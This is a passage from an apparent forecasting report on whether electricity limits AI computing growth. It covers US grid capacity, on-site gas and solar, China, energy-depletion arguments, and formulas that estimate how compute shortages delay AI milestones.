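A 76 percent increase in the whole electricity bill would add only about 5 percent to the total cost of the 1 GW data center modeled earlier.

### Whether power is the main obstacle

CSIS calls electricity the tightest constraint on American computing. It says the large cloud companies cannot get enough power even for the chips they already have, and that the country has effectively no spare capacity. The maximum output of American power plants has risen by 172 GW since 2010, but most of the new plants are wind and solar, which may produce little when demand peaks. PJM, a grid operator, counts a nuclear plant at 95 percent of its maximum output, coal at 84, gas at 78, onshore wind at 34 and solar at 13. Using those weights, CSIS finds that capacity has stagnated since 2010 and may have fallen.

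Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (December 2025) argues instead that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think. Ostrovsky makes the core argument that energy costs little compared with hardware, so a company that can pay for the chips can probably pay for the power.

Construction costs support this. Stargate's Abilene site will draw 1.2 GW and cost more than $40 billion, or about $33 billion per gigawatt. That is less than the earlier figure of $44 billion per gigawatt of servers, partly because the 1.2 GW includes cooling and other overheads. At $3,000 per kW, well above the $1,500 to $2,000 that Pandey and colleagues quote for small turbines and engines, a gas plant would cost $3 billion per gigawatt, about 9 percent of the data center's cost per gigawatt. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that a complete off-grid plant, including spare machines,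 costs about $5 billion per gigawatt of servers.

Using the $5 billion gas plant instead of grid electricity makes the data center about 3 percent more expensive to run, leaving aside maintenance. With the 13 percent yearly charge that Epoch AI's model applies to buildings, the plant costs $650 million a year. Gas at American prices, which stayed low through the Hormuz crisis, adds about 3 cents per kWh, or $210 million. The total is $860 million a year, compared with $590 million for grid electricity. If the owner had to recover the plant's cost as quickly as the servers' cost, at 24 percent a year, the increase would be about 10 percent.

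Waiting costs far more. In late 2025, Pandey and colleagues estimated that an AI cloud earned $10 billion to $12 billion per gigawatt a year, so a 400 MW data center that opens six months early brings in at least $2 billion extra. Holbrook and colleagues now put revenue at up to $100 billion per gigawatt a year for companies that sell access to their own best models, enough to pay for the power plant in about 20 days. That figure probably applies only to the most profitable use of the chips, but even at the older rate, the plant would cost only about half a year's revenue.

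This is consistent with CSIS's view that developers care far more about speed than about the price of power. The disagreement is about whether paying more brings new supply soon enough. A single developer can outbid a utility for a turbine, but higher prices help the industry as a whole only when they lead manufacturers to produce more.

Suppliers of on-site power have begun to expand. In December 2025 Pandey and colleagues counted 12 manufacturers with large orders for on-site data center power, and nine months later Holbrook and colleagues counted 22. Caterpillar is raising its output of large engines to nearly three times the 2024 level, and the engine maker INNIO plans to increase production from 3.5 GW a year in 2025 to about 10 GW a year by 2030. Epoch AI's view therefore fits the evidence up to late 2026 better, at least for the biggest developers. That view faces a harder test around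 2028, when SemiAnalysis expects the American grid to run out of spare capacity and the Texas grid operator forecasts a summer power shortage.

### Ways around the grid

On-site gas is the main alternative to grid power. When xAI's first Memphis data center opened in 2024, it could reportedly draw only 8 MW from the grid, so the company installed 422 MW of gas turbines. Holbrook and colleagues expect about 3 GW of American servers, roughly a tenth of the total, to run on such plants by the end of 2026. They also count 75 GW of firm orders, about 20 GW of it placed in the second quarter of 2026.

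Those orders will power less than 75 GW of servers, because a plant without a grid connection needs spare generators. OpenAI's site in Shackelford County, Texas, has more than 500 engines of 4.25 MW each, a total of over 2.1 GW, for 1.4 GW of servers. At that ratio, 75 GW of generators would run about 50 GW of servers. Some of the orders will also fall through, and generators from failed projects are already up for resale.

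Keeping such a plant stable is difficult. Power use at xAI's site jumped by 10 to 20 MW several times a second as the chips worked in step. Such swings wear out turbine shafts, and the company added 150 MW of batteries to absorb them. Modern turbines also burn cleanly only above about half their maximum output, so a sudden drop in demand can push emissions past the permitted level. Many owners plan to connect to the grid eventually and keep the generators as backup.

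Solar panels and batteries are quick to install and need no pipeline or air permit. Former officials from the Biden and first Trump administrations recommend them in Cipher's *Here are four fast solutions in the current ‘race’ for power*. In Texas, peak solar output rose from 4 GW in December 2020 to 29.8 GW in September 2025. But by PJM's weights it takes 6 GW of solar to replace 1 GW of gas at peak demand, and today's batteries run down after a few hours. A site with only solar and batteries also may not trip its circuit breakers during a short circuit, because solar panels and batteries deliver at most about twice their normal current, compared with five to ten times for engines and turbines. Solar will therefore probably be used mostly alongside gas or the grid.

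Brief cuts in demand may be the cheapest option. Grids are built to meet demand in a few peak hours a year and have spare capacity the rest of the time. Ostrovsky reports that if data centers cut their yearly energy use by 0.25 percent, all of it at peak times, the existing grid could free up 76 GW. For one data center, that equals shutting down completely for 22 hours a year. On Epoch AI's cost model, this would idle about $21 million worth of computing per gigawatt, which is trivial compared with the cost of a year's delay.

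The obstacle to having data centers cut their power use at peaks is mostly institutional. CSIS's *Power Access for AI* points out that no framework rewards large customers for cutting their use when power is scarce, and that planners assume every site draws its maximum at the same time. Data centers also need to be able to shut down parts of a training run without losing work. Still, some utilities now offer early connections that they can interrupt when the grid is strained. In early 2026, the US Department of Energy used emergency powers to move data centers onto their backup generators during peaks, according to Allianz.

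Spreading a training run over several sites helps when no single place has enough power, but not when the whole country is short of it. The largest American power plant produces about 7 GW, less than a 10 GW run would need. Google DeepMind has already trained Gemini models in several metropolitan areas at once, and in October 2025 Epoch AI outlined a 10 GW run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart. Epoch AI expected developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first, since distance slows the exchange of data and connecting distant sites takes a lot of fiber-optic cable.

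Nuclear power will add little before 2030. Microsoft has arranged for an 835 MW reactor at Three Mile Island to restart in 2028, but CSIS doesn't expect significant output from new reactor designs until the mid-2030s.

Google is also exploring data centers in orbit, where they can get sunlight almost all the time and don't need a grid connection. Supplying a gigawatt would take about 3 square kilometers of solar panels that convert a quarter of the sunlight. It would also take at least 1 square kilometer of radiators at room temperature, because heat can leave only as radiation in a vacuum. Orbital data centers are very unlikely to make a large contribution by 2030 because all this equipment would have to be launched and maintained.

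### The United States and China

Hazy Research's *Maximizing American Gross Domestic Intelligence with Hybrid Inference* (2025) treats a country's AI capacity as the smaller of the computing its chips could do and the computing its power could support. By that measure, the United States is short of power and China is short of chips.

Fortune (2025) reported that the technology analyst Rui Ma, after touring Chinese AI sites in 2025, wrote that people there considered energy a "solved problem". China added 543 GW of generating capacity that year, according to the newsletter *Power Divide*. Tech Trenches' *China Built the Grid Under the AI War* gives 434 GW for wind and solar alone, against 53 GW of new large-scale generation and storage of all kinds in the United States. This comparison overstates the difference, because only part of wind and solar capacity can be relied on at peak demand.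 But even if all 434 GW were counted at 13 percent, the share that the US grid operator PJM credits to solar, they would provide 56 GW at peak demand.

Little of this power goes to AI computing. American export controls keep the best chips out of China, and Huawei made only a few hundred thousand advanced AI chips in 2025, according to public US estimates. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's large data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* puts the overall American advantage at about tenfold. Liang Wenfeng, who runs the Chinese developer DeepSeek, said in 2024 that money had never been a problem for his company but the ban on advanced chips was.

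Cheap and plentiful power lets Chinese developers use less efficient chips, but they still need enough of them. China's power supply therefore affects a forecast only if China makes or imports many more chips. If it does, a shortage of American power will hold back AI worldwide much less. American data centers also depend on China, which is the largest producer of the transformers and switchgear they are waiting for.

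### Three paths to 2030

The table starts from 28 GW of AI power in the United States at the end of 2026. The last column assumes that chips become 1.4 times as efficient each year.

| Path | US AI power, end of 2030 | Growth in power per year | Growth in computing per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50 GW | 16% | 1.6-fold |
| Middle | 100 GW | 37% | 1.9-fold |
| High | 200 GW | 63% | 2.3-fold |

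If the United States keeps half of the world's AI power, the worldwide totals are twice as large.

The low path is close to the International Energy Agency's forecast for 2030. Mytton's *AI data center energy in 2026* compares that forecast with the other main estimates. The agency expects all American data centers to use 426 billion kWh, while a newer EPRI study gives a range of 383 billion to 793 billion. If other computing uses about 150 billion kWh and AI data centers run at 70 percent of capacity on average, the agency's figure leaves about 45 GW for AI. But the low path adds only 5 or 6 GW a year, less than half of what the country seems to have added in 2026, so it would require a sharp slowdown, caused by either the grid or weaker demand for AI.

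On the same assumptions, the top of EPRI's range allows about 105 GW, close to the middle path. Mytton distrusts such high scenarios because earlier forecasts underestimated how much efficiency would improve. That concern is reasonable for electricity use in general, but AI developers have so far used efficiency gains to do more computing. Other evidence supports the middle path. Ostrovsky expects 100 GW if current trends continue, and CSIS cites more than 80 GW of data centers under development that could open by 2030. Anthropic predicted in 2025 that American AI would need at least 50 GW by 2028, and the middle path reaches 53 GW at the end of that year. The middle path requires 18 GW of new power a year, which the on-site gas orders could largely cover if most of them arrive on time.

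Applying EPRI's growth rates of 60 to 70 percent a year to the newer starting figure gives the high path, which adds about 43 GW a year. The United States built gas plants at that pace from 2001 to 2005, when it added over 220 GW, but turbine makers then had room for the orders. This time, engines, fuel cells, solar and flexible demand would all have to grow quickly together. Flexible demand could contribute the most, since 76 GW of freed capacity would cover nearly half of the increase.

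The middle path looks most likely, and the low path somewhat more likely than the high one, because a project needs permits, fuel, equipment and workers all at once, and a delay in any of them holds it up. On all three paths, total computing grows more slowly than the 2026 rate of 2.6-fold a year. Growth in the largest training runs need not slow as much. A 10 GW run would use a tenth of American AI power on the middle path and a fifth on the low one, and a developer short of power can cut back on serving customers before it cuts back on training.

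## If energy becomes scarcer for decades

All three paths to 2030 assume that the United States keeps adding power. Some writers instead expect energy to become scarcer for decades as the world uses up its best coal, oil and gas, shrinking the industrial economy that makes chips and data centers. In *What is the probability that future AI development will be seriously delayed*, a 2025 post on the online forum LessWrong, a new member asked how likely this was to delay or end AI development. The poster pointed out that even a data center with its own reactor depends on oil to mine, process and ship its materials. The poster did not want to rule out the gloomiest view in the debate, that people will return to a pre-industrial standard of living, but could not put a probability on it.

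### Energy return on investment

The argument for decline usually starts from energy return on investment (EROI), the energy obtained for each unit of energy spent on obtaining it. Oil companies, for example, use energy to drill, pump and refine. The share left for everyone else is

net energy = 1 − 1/EROI

At an EROI of 20, 95 percent of the energy produced is left for other uses, compared with 90 percent at 10, 67 percent at 3 and 33 percent at 1.5. Halving the EROI from 20 to 10 therefore reduces the remaining energy only slightly, while halving it from 3 to 1.5 cuts it by about half. Researchers call the steep part of this curve the "net energy cliff", according to The Ecologist's *Fossil fuels and energy investment*.

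How close fossil fuels seem to be to the cliff depends on where researchers measure their EROI. Crude oil at the well has a higher EROI than gasoline at the pump, because refining and transport take energy too. *Estimation of useful-stage energy returns on investment for fossil fuels* (Aramendia, Brockway and colleagues, 2024) found that the average EROI of fossil fuels, measured as fuels and electricity delivered to users, fell from 9.6 in 1971 to 8.5 in 2020. That lowered net energy only from 90 to 88 percent of the energy delivered. At that pace, the EROI would take about 150 years to reach 5, and net energy would then still be 80 percent. The true EROI values are somewhat lower, because the estimate leaves out the energy used to build wells, mines and refineries. The decline could also speed up as the best deposits run out.

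### The depletion argument

In his 2012 essay *Ruthless Extrapolation*, the physicist Tom Murphy compares fossil fuels to an inheritance. People can use them only once, so their use looks like a brief spike on a long enough timescale. Murphy argues that this surplus energy made possible much of the progress that forecasters extrapolate. He also gives examples of trends that stopped. Transatlantic crossings got 5.7 percent faster each year after the airplane arrived. Had that continued, the trip would have taken 19 minutes by 2012, but the three-hour Concorde proved too expensive to run. In Alaska, prospectors found copper ore with up to 70 percent metal in 1900, and miners had exhausted it by 1938. Typical ore now contains less than 1 percent.

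Murphy gave no date for the end of growth and thought growth had a decent chance of continuing for years, possibly decades. His argument therefore has little bearing on an AI milestone expected in the next ten years.

*The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book by researchers at MIT, uses a computer model called World3, in which population, industry, food, pollution and nonrenewable resources affect one another. As resources run down, industry has to put more of its capital into extraction, which leaves less for farms, services and new factories. In the "business as usual" scenario, living standards stop rising around 2020 and begin to collapse around 2030. If the world has twice the resources, pollution causes the collapse instead. Very fast technological progress prevents a collapse, but the rising cost of the technology eventually causes a milder decline.

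*Update to Limits to Growth* (Branderhorst, now publishing as Gaya Herrington, 2020) compared four scenarios from the model's 2004 version with data on ten variables. The fast-technology scenario fit best or tied for best on seven variables, double resources on six, business as usual on four, and deliberate limits on growth on three.

This is weak evidence that decline is coming, although the LessWrong poster took it as confirmation. The two scenarios that fit best hardly differ before 2020, and only one ends in collapse. All four scenarios fit the data on nonrenewable resources about equally well, so the comparison cannot show whether depletion has begun to hold back the economy. Every scenario had mortality rising by then, but actual mortality was not rising, and food per person was higher than in any scenario.

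*Recalibration of limits to growth* (Nebel, 2023) adjusted the model to fit newer data. The recalibrated model still produced a collapse in the coming decade, though its peaks were higher and came a few years later. But most critics dispute the model's structure, which recalibration doesn't change.

### Substitutes for fossil fuels

Critics such as the economist Robert Solow objected that World3 has no prices. When a resource becomes scarce, its price rises, and people use less of it or switch to something else. Branderhorst replies that Solow also expected the public to demand higher taxes on scarce resources, which has not happened. That is a fair point about taxes, but buyers respond to high prices even without a tax. A reader of Murphy's essay compared the process to buffalo hunting, where some hunters became ranchers once buffalo were so rare that raising cattle was cheaper.

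One participant in the LessWrong discussion made a similar objection to Herrington's work. In World3's scenarios, people can use resources more efficiently but can't replace nonrenewable resources with renewable ones. The participant thought this assumption was reasonable in 1972 but not in the 2020s.

The same person pointed out that oil is mainly a transport fuel. In 2025 coal supplied 33 percent of the world's electricity, gas 21.8 percent, and all other fossil fuels, including oil, 2.6 percent, according to GMK Center's *Solar energy is growing at a record pace worldwide* (2026). An oil shortage would therefore hurt AI mainly by making mining, shipping and construction more expensive. A shortage of coal and gas would affect data centers directly.

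Sunlight could replace both many times over. The LessWrong reply puts the total solar resource at 170,000 terawatts (TW, trillions of watts) and humanity's total energy use at less than 20 TW. Panels that convert a fifth of the light would need about 0.06 percent of the resource to supply 20 TW. Nuclear fuel is less abundant. The reply estimates that the world's extractable uranium would yield 350,000 terawatt-hours (TWh, billions of kWh) of electricity in ordinary reactors, only about 12 years of present electricity consumption. Thorium might provide a hundred times as much, and breeder reactors would also extend the supply by turning more of the uranium into usable fuel.

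Given these totals, a decline is not physically inevitable, but people may not build enough panels and reactors in time. The participant conceded that a grid running only on renewables would still be unrealistically hard and expensive without a lot of hydroelectric or geothermal power.

### Solar and battery evidence

Ember's *Global Electricity Review 2026* (2026) reports that solar output rose by 636 TWh in 2025 to 2,778 TWh, more than ten times the 2015 level. That increase met three-quarters of the growth in world electricity demand. On the middle path, AI data centers worldwide would have 200 GW of power in 2030 and use about 1,200 TWh a year if they ran at 70 percent of capacity. Two years of solar growth at the 2025 rate would add that much annual output, though other users also want the electricity.

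Batteries are catching up with solar, and those installed in 2025 can shift 14 percent of that year's new solar output to other times of day. *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026) reports that the installed cost of large four-hour batteries fell by nearly 30 percent in 2025, to about $140 per kWh of storage, which is 95 percent less than in 2010.

Solar with enough storage to supply power around the clock costs 5.4 to 8.2 cents per kWh in sunny regions, compared with more than 10 cents for new gas plants, according to pv magazine's *Firm solar and storage costs fall to $54/MWh, says IRENA* (2026). The US data center in Epoch AI's cost model pays 8.34 cents. The solar figures exclude grid charges, and solar costs more in cloudy places, but the figures suggest a rough ceiling on long-run electricity prices for a developer who can choose the site.

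That ceiling could rise if fossil fuels became scarce, because the factories that make panels and batteries still run largely on them. This makes the EROI of solar power a useful second test. Aramendia and colleagues reviewed published estimates and give medians of 11.4 for solar and 23.6 for wind. They calculate that renewable electricity needs an EROI of only 4.6 to deliver as much useful energy as the present mix of fossil fuels, because electric motors and heaters waste much less energy than engines and boilers. Solar and wind stayed above 4.6 in eight American and European scenarios that accounted for storage and wasted surplus output, but solar often fell short of the 9.0 needed to match coal alone and the 10.6 needed to match gas.

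Home systems give similar figures. In *The energetic implications of introducing lithium-ion batteries into distributed photovoltaic systems*, Davidsson Kurland and Benson (2019) found that systems with a grid connection to take the surplus had an EROI of 14 in Alaska and 27 in Arizona. Stanford University (2019) reports that adding a battery and charging it before sending surplus to the grid lowers the return by 21 percent. That implies an EROI of roughly 11 to 21, so 91 to 95 percent of the energy is left. With neither a battery nor a grid connection, the EROI falls to 7 in Alaska, which still leaves 86 percent. However, home batteries only cover the evening, and building enough storage for a dark winter week would take far more energy. Even doubling the battery's size reduced the EROI further in the same study.

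Another objection is that solar needs most of its energy up front, so if people wait until fuel is scarce, they may not have enough left to build the replacement. Murphy calls this the energy trap. Aramendia and colleagues give energy payback times of 0.7 to 3.1 years for solar. At those values, the panels that added 636 TWh of generation in 2025 took between 450 and 2,000 TWh to make, or about 2 to 7 percent of the world's electricity consumption. Even the upper figure is less than the 2,778 TWh that all solar panels produced that year. Solar therefore already produces more energy than its expansion uses, although a much faster build-out could temporarily reduce the net energy it supplies.

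The evidence doesn't support a forecast that depletion will cause energy supply to decline for decades. A forecaster could reasonably put the chance of such a decline before 2040 at a few percent. War or political breakdown is probably a more worrying cause than depletion.

### Whether AI could outbid other users

The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* gives the world's electricity supply in 2025 as 28,600 TWh. If that supply shrank by 2 percent a year for ten years, it would fall to about 23,400 TWh. AI data centers now use around 350 TWh a year. If their use grew to 1,200 TWh over the same decade, they would need 5 percent of the remaining supply, and everyone else would have to cut consumption by 22 percent, compared with 18 or 19 percent without that growth.

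AI companies could probably outbid other buyers for that electricity in an open auction. At 2026 rents, the owner of an H100 can afford $1.18 per kWh, far more than most households or factories. Ability to pay also mattered between countries in 2026. The IEA expects EU electricity use to grow by 2 percent despite much higher prices, while Bangladesh and Pakistan, which also import LNG but can afford less of it, had to cut back.

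But the rent comes from customers in the same shrinking economy. If the rent fell by 90 percent, the owner could pay only about 12 cents. Rents would fall less if AI did work that companies otherwise pay people to do, since a company short of money has more reason to cut its wage bill.

A chipmaker can outbid others for whatever is on sale, but it can't buy the output of a refinery that has gone bankrupt or whose government has banned exports. China is the dominant refiner of 19 out of 20 minerals that the energy industry depends on, with an average market share of about 70 percent, and some of these minerals are crucial for AI chips, according to the IEA's *As risks multiply in a world thirsty for energy*. If chipmakers could no longer get the minerals they need, existing chips would run for several more years, and then computing capacity would start to shrink.

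Investors might pull out even sooner. Data centers and chip factories take years to earn back their cost, so they would be hard to finance if investors expected a long decline. The switch to solar would also slow, because solar needs nearly all its money at the start. Dardour and colleagues report that the cost of capital, not technology, already limits renewable energy in many markets.

Finally, governments might not let AI companies bid for energy. The Times of Israel's *Iran war sparked ‘largest threat’ to energy security in history* reports that governments tried to shelter consumers from the energy shock in 2026. Local officials were also blocking data centers that year, even while the electricity supply was growing. A government that has to ration power to households might cut off data centers first. Or it might protect them for national security, as Epoch AI expected Taiwan to do with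 its chip factories.

### Signs of lasting scarcity

A temporary energy shock ends when its cause ends. Three months before the Hormuz crisis, the IEA's *In a volatile world, energy security takes centre stage* described a large surplus of oil and subdued prices, so depletion did not cause the crisis. *Hormuz supply shock reshaping how countries meet their energy needs* (2026) reported that the Gulf had lost 2.8 billion barrels of oil supply by November 2026, but that the agency still thought a lasting peace could push prices down. Süddeutsche Zeitung's *Erstmals wird weltweit mehr gekühlt als geheizt* reported that world oil stocks rose by 52 million barrels in October, as supply exceeded demand for the first time since the war began.

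Prices that stayed high for five years or more after shipping resumed would be a sign of lasting scarcity, especially if heavy investment failed to raise production. A fall in the EROI of delivered fossil fuels from 8.5 toward 5 within a decade or two would be another sign.

A sustained rise in the cost of solar panels and batteries would be more worrying, because they are the main substitute. Dardour and colleagues expect higher commodity prices to raise installation costs in the near term, and they report that investment in clean-technology factories has roughly halved since 2023. But investment may have fallen because the industry had already built too many factories. China alone can reportedly make about 1,000 GW of panels a year, while the world installed about 600 GW in 2025, according to Ta Nea's *Ηλιακή ενέργεια* (2026).

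Oil consumption could fall because energy is getting scarcer or because people have found better alternatives. The IEA's middle scenario has oil demand peaking around 2030 as people switch to electric cars and other alternatives. If consumption falls while oil is cheap, the cause is better alternatives, but scarcity is probably the cause if oil stays expensive and electricity use falls too.

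## Turning a shortage of computing into a delay

An energy shortage can reduce a developer's computing once, after which growth continues at the old rate, or it can slow the growth itself. A one-time loss delays every later milestone by the same amount of time, but slower growth delays distant milestones more than near ones, so the two cases need separate formulas.

### A one-time loss of computing

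When computing becomes more expensive, a developer on a fixed budget buys less of it and needs some time to catch up:

delay = ln(cost ratio) / ln(yearly growth)

Doubling the electricity price makes an H100 about 15 percent more expensive to own and run, which is a cost ratio of 1.15. If computing speed grows 3.28-fold a year, as at the largest single sites, the delay is

0.140 / 1.188 = 0.12 years

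or about six weeks. A developer that loses half its computing falls seven months behind, and one that loses nine-tenths falls just under two years behind. Better algorithms also help to make up the loss. If they improve threefold a year, the 15 percent costs only about three weeks.

The same price rise causes a longer delay when computing is already growing slowly. If power stops growing, computing grows only because chips become more efficient, at 1.43-fold a year, and making up a 15 percent shortfall takes nearly five months.

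### Slower growth

The time a developer needs to multiply its computing by 100 is

time = ln(100) / ln(yearly growth)

On the current trend, a hundredfold increase in computing takes 4.605 / 1.188 = 3.9 years. If power grows only 1.3-fold a year, a rate between the low and middle paths to 2030, computing grows 1.3 × 1.43 = 1.86-fold a year and the same increase takes 7.4 years. With no growth in power, it takes 12.9 years.

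However, milestones depend on effective compute, which grows with better algorithms as well as more hardware. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the natural logarithm of 3 (1.099) is added to that of yearly hardware growth (1.188), and a 100-fold increase in effective compute takes 4.605 / (1.188 + 1.099) = 2.0 years on trend.

With power frozen, the time depends on algorithmic progress. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, the time rises to 3.2 years. But algorithmic progress may slow in proportion to the growth in computing, whose logarithmic rate falls to 30 percent of its former value. Algorithms would then improve only 1.39-fold a year, and the time would be 6.7 years.

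| Growth in power per year | Growth in computing per year | 100 times the computing | 100 times the effective compute, algorithms independent of computing | 100 times the effective compute, algorithms slow in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3-fold (trend) | 3.28-fold | 3.9 years | 2.0 years | 2.0 years |
| 1.3-fold | 1.86-fold | 7.4 years | 2.7 years | 3.9 years |
| None | 1.43-fold | 12.9 years | 3.2 years | 6.7 years |

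Freezing power therefore causes a delay of between a little over one year and almost five years, depending on how much algorithmic progress relies on computing. If half of it does, the time is 4.3 years, which is a delay of 2.3 years.

A shortage that begins later affects only the distance still to cover at that point:

delay = time left on the old trend × (old growth rate / new growth rate − 1)

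Both growth rates here are logarithms of the yearly growth in effective compute. The earlier example of AI that matches people at most work used somewhat different rates: computing grew 4.5-fold a year and algorithms improved 2.5-fold, so the old growth rate is 1.504 + 0.916 = 2.42. Power stopped growing at the end of 2030, with 1.7 years left. With independent algorithms, the new rate is 0.358 + 0.916 = 1.274, and the delay is

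1.7 × (2.42 / 1.274 − 1) = 1.5 years

If algorithmic progress slows in proportion to growth in computing, both fall to 24 percent of their old rates (0.358 / 1.504). This delays the milestone by about five and a half years, from the autumn of 2032 to early 2038.

The threefold rate in the table is uncertain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists estimates of 3-fold a year for pretraining (the first and usually largest stage of training) and of 3.5-fold and 10-fold for the whole process. Another estimate for pretraining is 1.5-fold for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest. At 10-fold a year, frozen power delays the hundredfold increase by five months if algorithms are independent of computing and by three years if they are not. At 1.5-fold, the delays are about three and seven years, respectively.

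### How much algorithms depend on computing

Algorithmic progress could depend on computing because some methods help only in large training runs, or because researchers need computing for the experiments that lead to new methods.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on the size of training runs. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result in language modeling by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed well-known improvements from a small model and measured how much more computing it needed. Together, the improvements reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of 10. Adding published estimates for improvements they had not tested brought the total reduction for small models to less than a factor of 100.

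The researchers found much of the missing gain when they varied the amount of computing. They compared transformers, the design behind today's language models, with LSTMs, an older design. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023 gave a ratio of 352. A better rule for dividing computing between the size of a model and its training data contributed another factor of 3.7 at that scale. Measured in orders of magnitude, these two changes account for 88 percent of the gain the researchers could reconstruct. They conclude that energy constraints or other limits on computing could substantially slow algorithmic progress.

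Algorithmic progress might slow by less than 88 percent if computing stopped growing. At 2017 levels of computing, the transformer already had an advantage of about 77 times, so developers stuck at that level would still have gained a great deal by switching to it, though they would have missed the later growth in its advantage. A new design discovered during a power shortage could help in the same way. The experiments also left out newer methods, such as training models to reason, and used models with at most 29 million adjustable values, so the result for 2023 rests on a long extrapolation.

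Other researchers have noted the problem without measuring it. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, assumes algorithmic gains are the same at all scales but warns that one innovation might cut the computing needed by a factor of two for a small AI model and ten for a very large one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) makes the same assumption in its main estimate of algorithmic progress and leaves gains that vary with scale for future work.

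Cunningham and colleagues, however, report that the time it takes to train a model as good as OpenAI's GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, so small models have evidently improved a lot too. But some of the gain may have come from faster chips, which also shorten training.

It is less clear how much computing experiments need. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90 percent of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and 10 percent for final training runs. Researchers evidently use a lot of computing when they can get it, but they might manage with less. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to test this with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. In their basic model, computing and research labor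 are substitutes, so more or better researchers can make up for scarce computing. In a second version, which accounts for the need to scale up experiments as the leading models grow, the two are complements, and extra researchers help much less. The data do not show which version is right.

METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that algorithmic progress depends more weakly on computing. If it simply followed computing, it would be hard to explain how the pace doubled without faster growth in training compute. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, METR also observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, although Anthropic redacted the details. But nobody has yet seen how Anthropic's researchers, human or AI, would perform if their computing stopped growing.

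Both 3.2 and 6.7 years are therefore possible, and the halfway case, 4.3 years, is a reasonable central estimate.

### A model in which progress follows computing

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, work out what happens if algorithmic progress depends entirely on computing. Their model has two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

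Y is the time horizon at a 50 percent success rate, C is training compute, A is the gain from algorithms, and E is the computing used for experiments. F can be any smooth function. The exponent λ measures how much additional experiments help, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

If E grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that of E. Time horizons and computing both grew at constant rates between 2019 and 2025. Given this, the equations imply that the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of computing, assuming that training and experiments keep the same shares of computing. Halving the growth rate of computing would then halve that of the time horizon. One estimate of λ/β for OpenAI is about 0.95, close to the ratio of 0.92 in the proportional column of the table.

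As a check, Whitfill and colleagues compared models within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members use the same algorithms but different amounts of training compute. Models with ten times the compute had time horizons nearly three times as long, and the relationship held fairly well over about four orders of magnitude. The gains seemed to shrink somewhat for the largest models.

The forecast uses OpenAI's own spending projections, under which growth in computing slows from about 2028. AI would then complete one-month tasks half the time in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. An 80 percent success rate on these tasks would come seven years late. This delay is longer because AI reaches 80 percent success later than 50 percent, so more of the progress has to happen after the slowdown.

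Whitfill and colleagues also varied their assumptions. Adding human researchers made little difference. If computing grew half as fast, growth in the time horizon would fall by 45 percent instead of 50. But when they assumed that the gains from training compute shrink as models grow, the delay in reaching one-week tasks at 50 percent success rose from two years to seven.

The model assumes that AI research cannot speed itself up without more computing, and its dates extrapolate from the slower progress before 2026. METR's findings since then count against strict proportionality. The seven years are therefore best read as the delay a slowdown in computing would cause if better algorithms could not compensate.

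### Longer lead times

Growth in computing may slow even if power is available, because larger projects take longer. In 2025 Epoch AI argued that investors would pay for perhaps a tenfold expansion, wait to see whether the resulting AI made money, and then decide on the next, rather than pay for a thousandfold expansion all at once. The length of each step depends on the lead time between planning a project and deploying the new model.

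Renting chips takes almost no time, and buying up to $1 billion worth takes about half a year. A $3 billion data center takes one to two years to build, and a very large data center or power plant takes two to three. An investment of around $300 billion might need new chip factories, which take four or five years. Epoch AI estimated that each tenfold increase in a developer's stock of computing adds about a year to the lead time.

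The delay grows because each step takes longer than the one before. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of computing in 2025 and was increasing it 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would have had a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Allowing for longer lead times, Epoch AI expected it around 2035. The estimate is rough, and Epoch AI acknowledged that the added lead time could be only four months per tenfold increase.

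Developers can avoid some of this delay by moving computing from other uses to training, which Epoch AI thought could keep training compute growing fivefold a year for another one or two years. They can also build faster, as xAI did when it finished its first Memphis data center in 122 days. By November 2026 the world's AI computing capacity was still growing 2.6-fold a year, so any slowdown from lead times was not yet clear. The long waits for turbines and grid connections suggest that the argument was right about power, at least for developers who depend on the grid.

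### Losing nine-tenths of the computing

A 2026 analysis estimated how much a developer's progress would slow if its computing were suddenly cut to a tenth during a takeoff, the period in which AI rapidly automates AI research. It used a modified version of a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the median case, progress that would take one year if computing stopped growing would take about six years after the cut, with an 80 percent interval of 3.5 to 8 years.

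The slowdown is less than tenfold because better algorithms replace some of the lost computing. But the developer needs more of them to reach the same capability, and they get harder to find. If research on algorithms immediately slows by a factor f, the overall slowdown is

N = (f × 10^β)^(1/(1+β))

with β again describing how quickly ideas get harder to find. For example, if f is 3.6 and β is 1, N is 6. If β is very large, algorithms can hardly compensate at all, and N approaches 10. If β is close to zero, N is close to f.

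The analysis counts algorithmic improvements only toward computing done after their discovery. Many simpler models multiply all past computing by today's algorithmic gain, as if the developer had used the new methods all along. This simplification matters little while computing grows quickly, but it understates the harm from a sudden cut in computing.

Energy problems rarely cause losses this large, since existing data centers usually keep their power, but rationing or war damage could cause them. If normal growth resumed right after the cut, the delay would be only one to two years by the formulas above. The factor of six applies when computing stays at a tenth.

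### Delaying one training run

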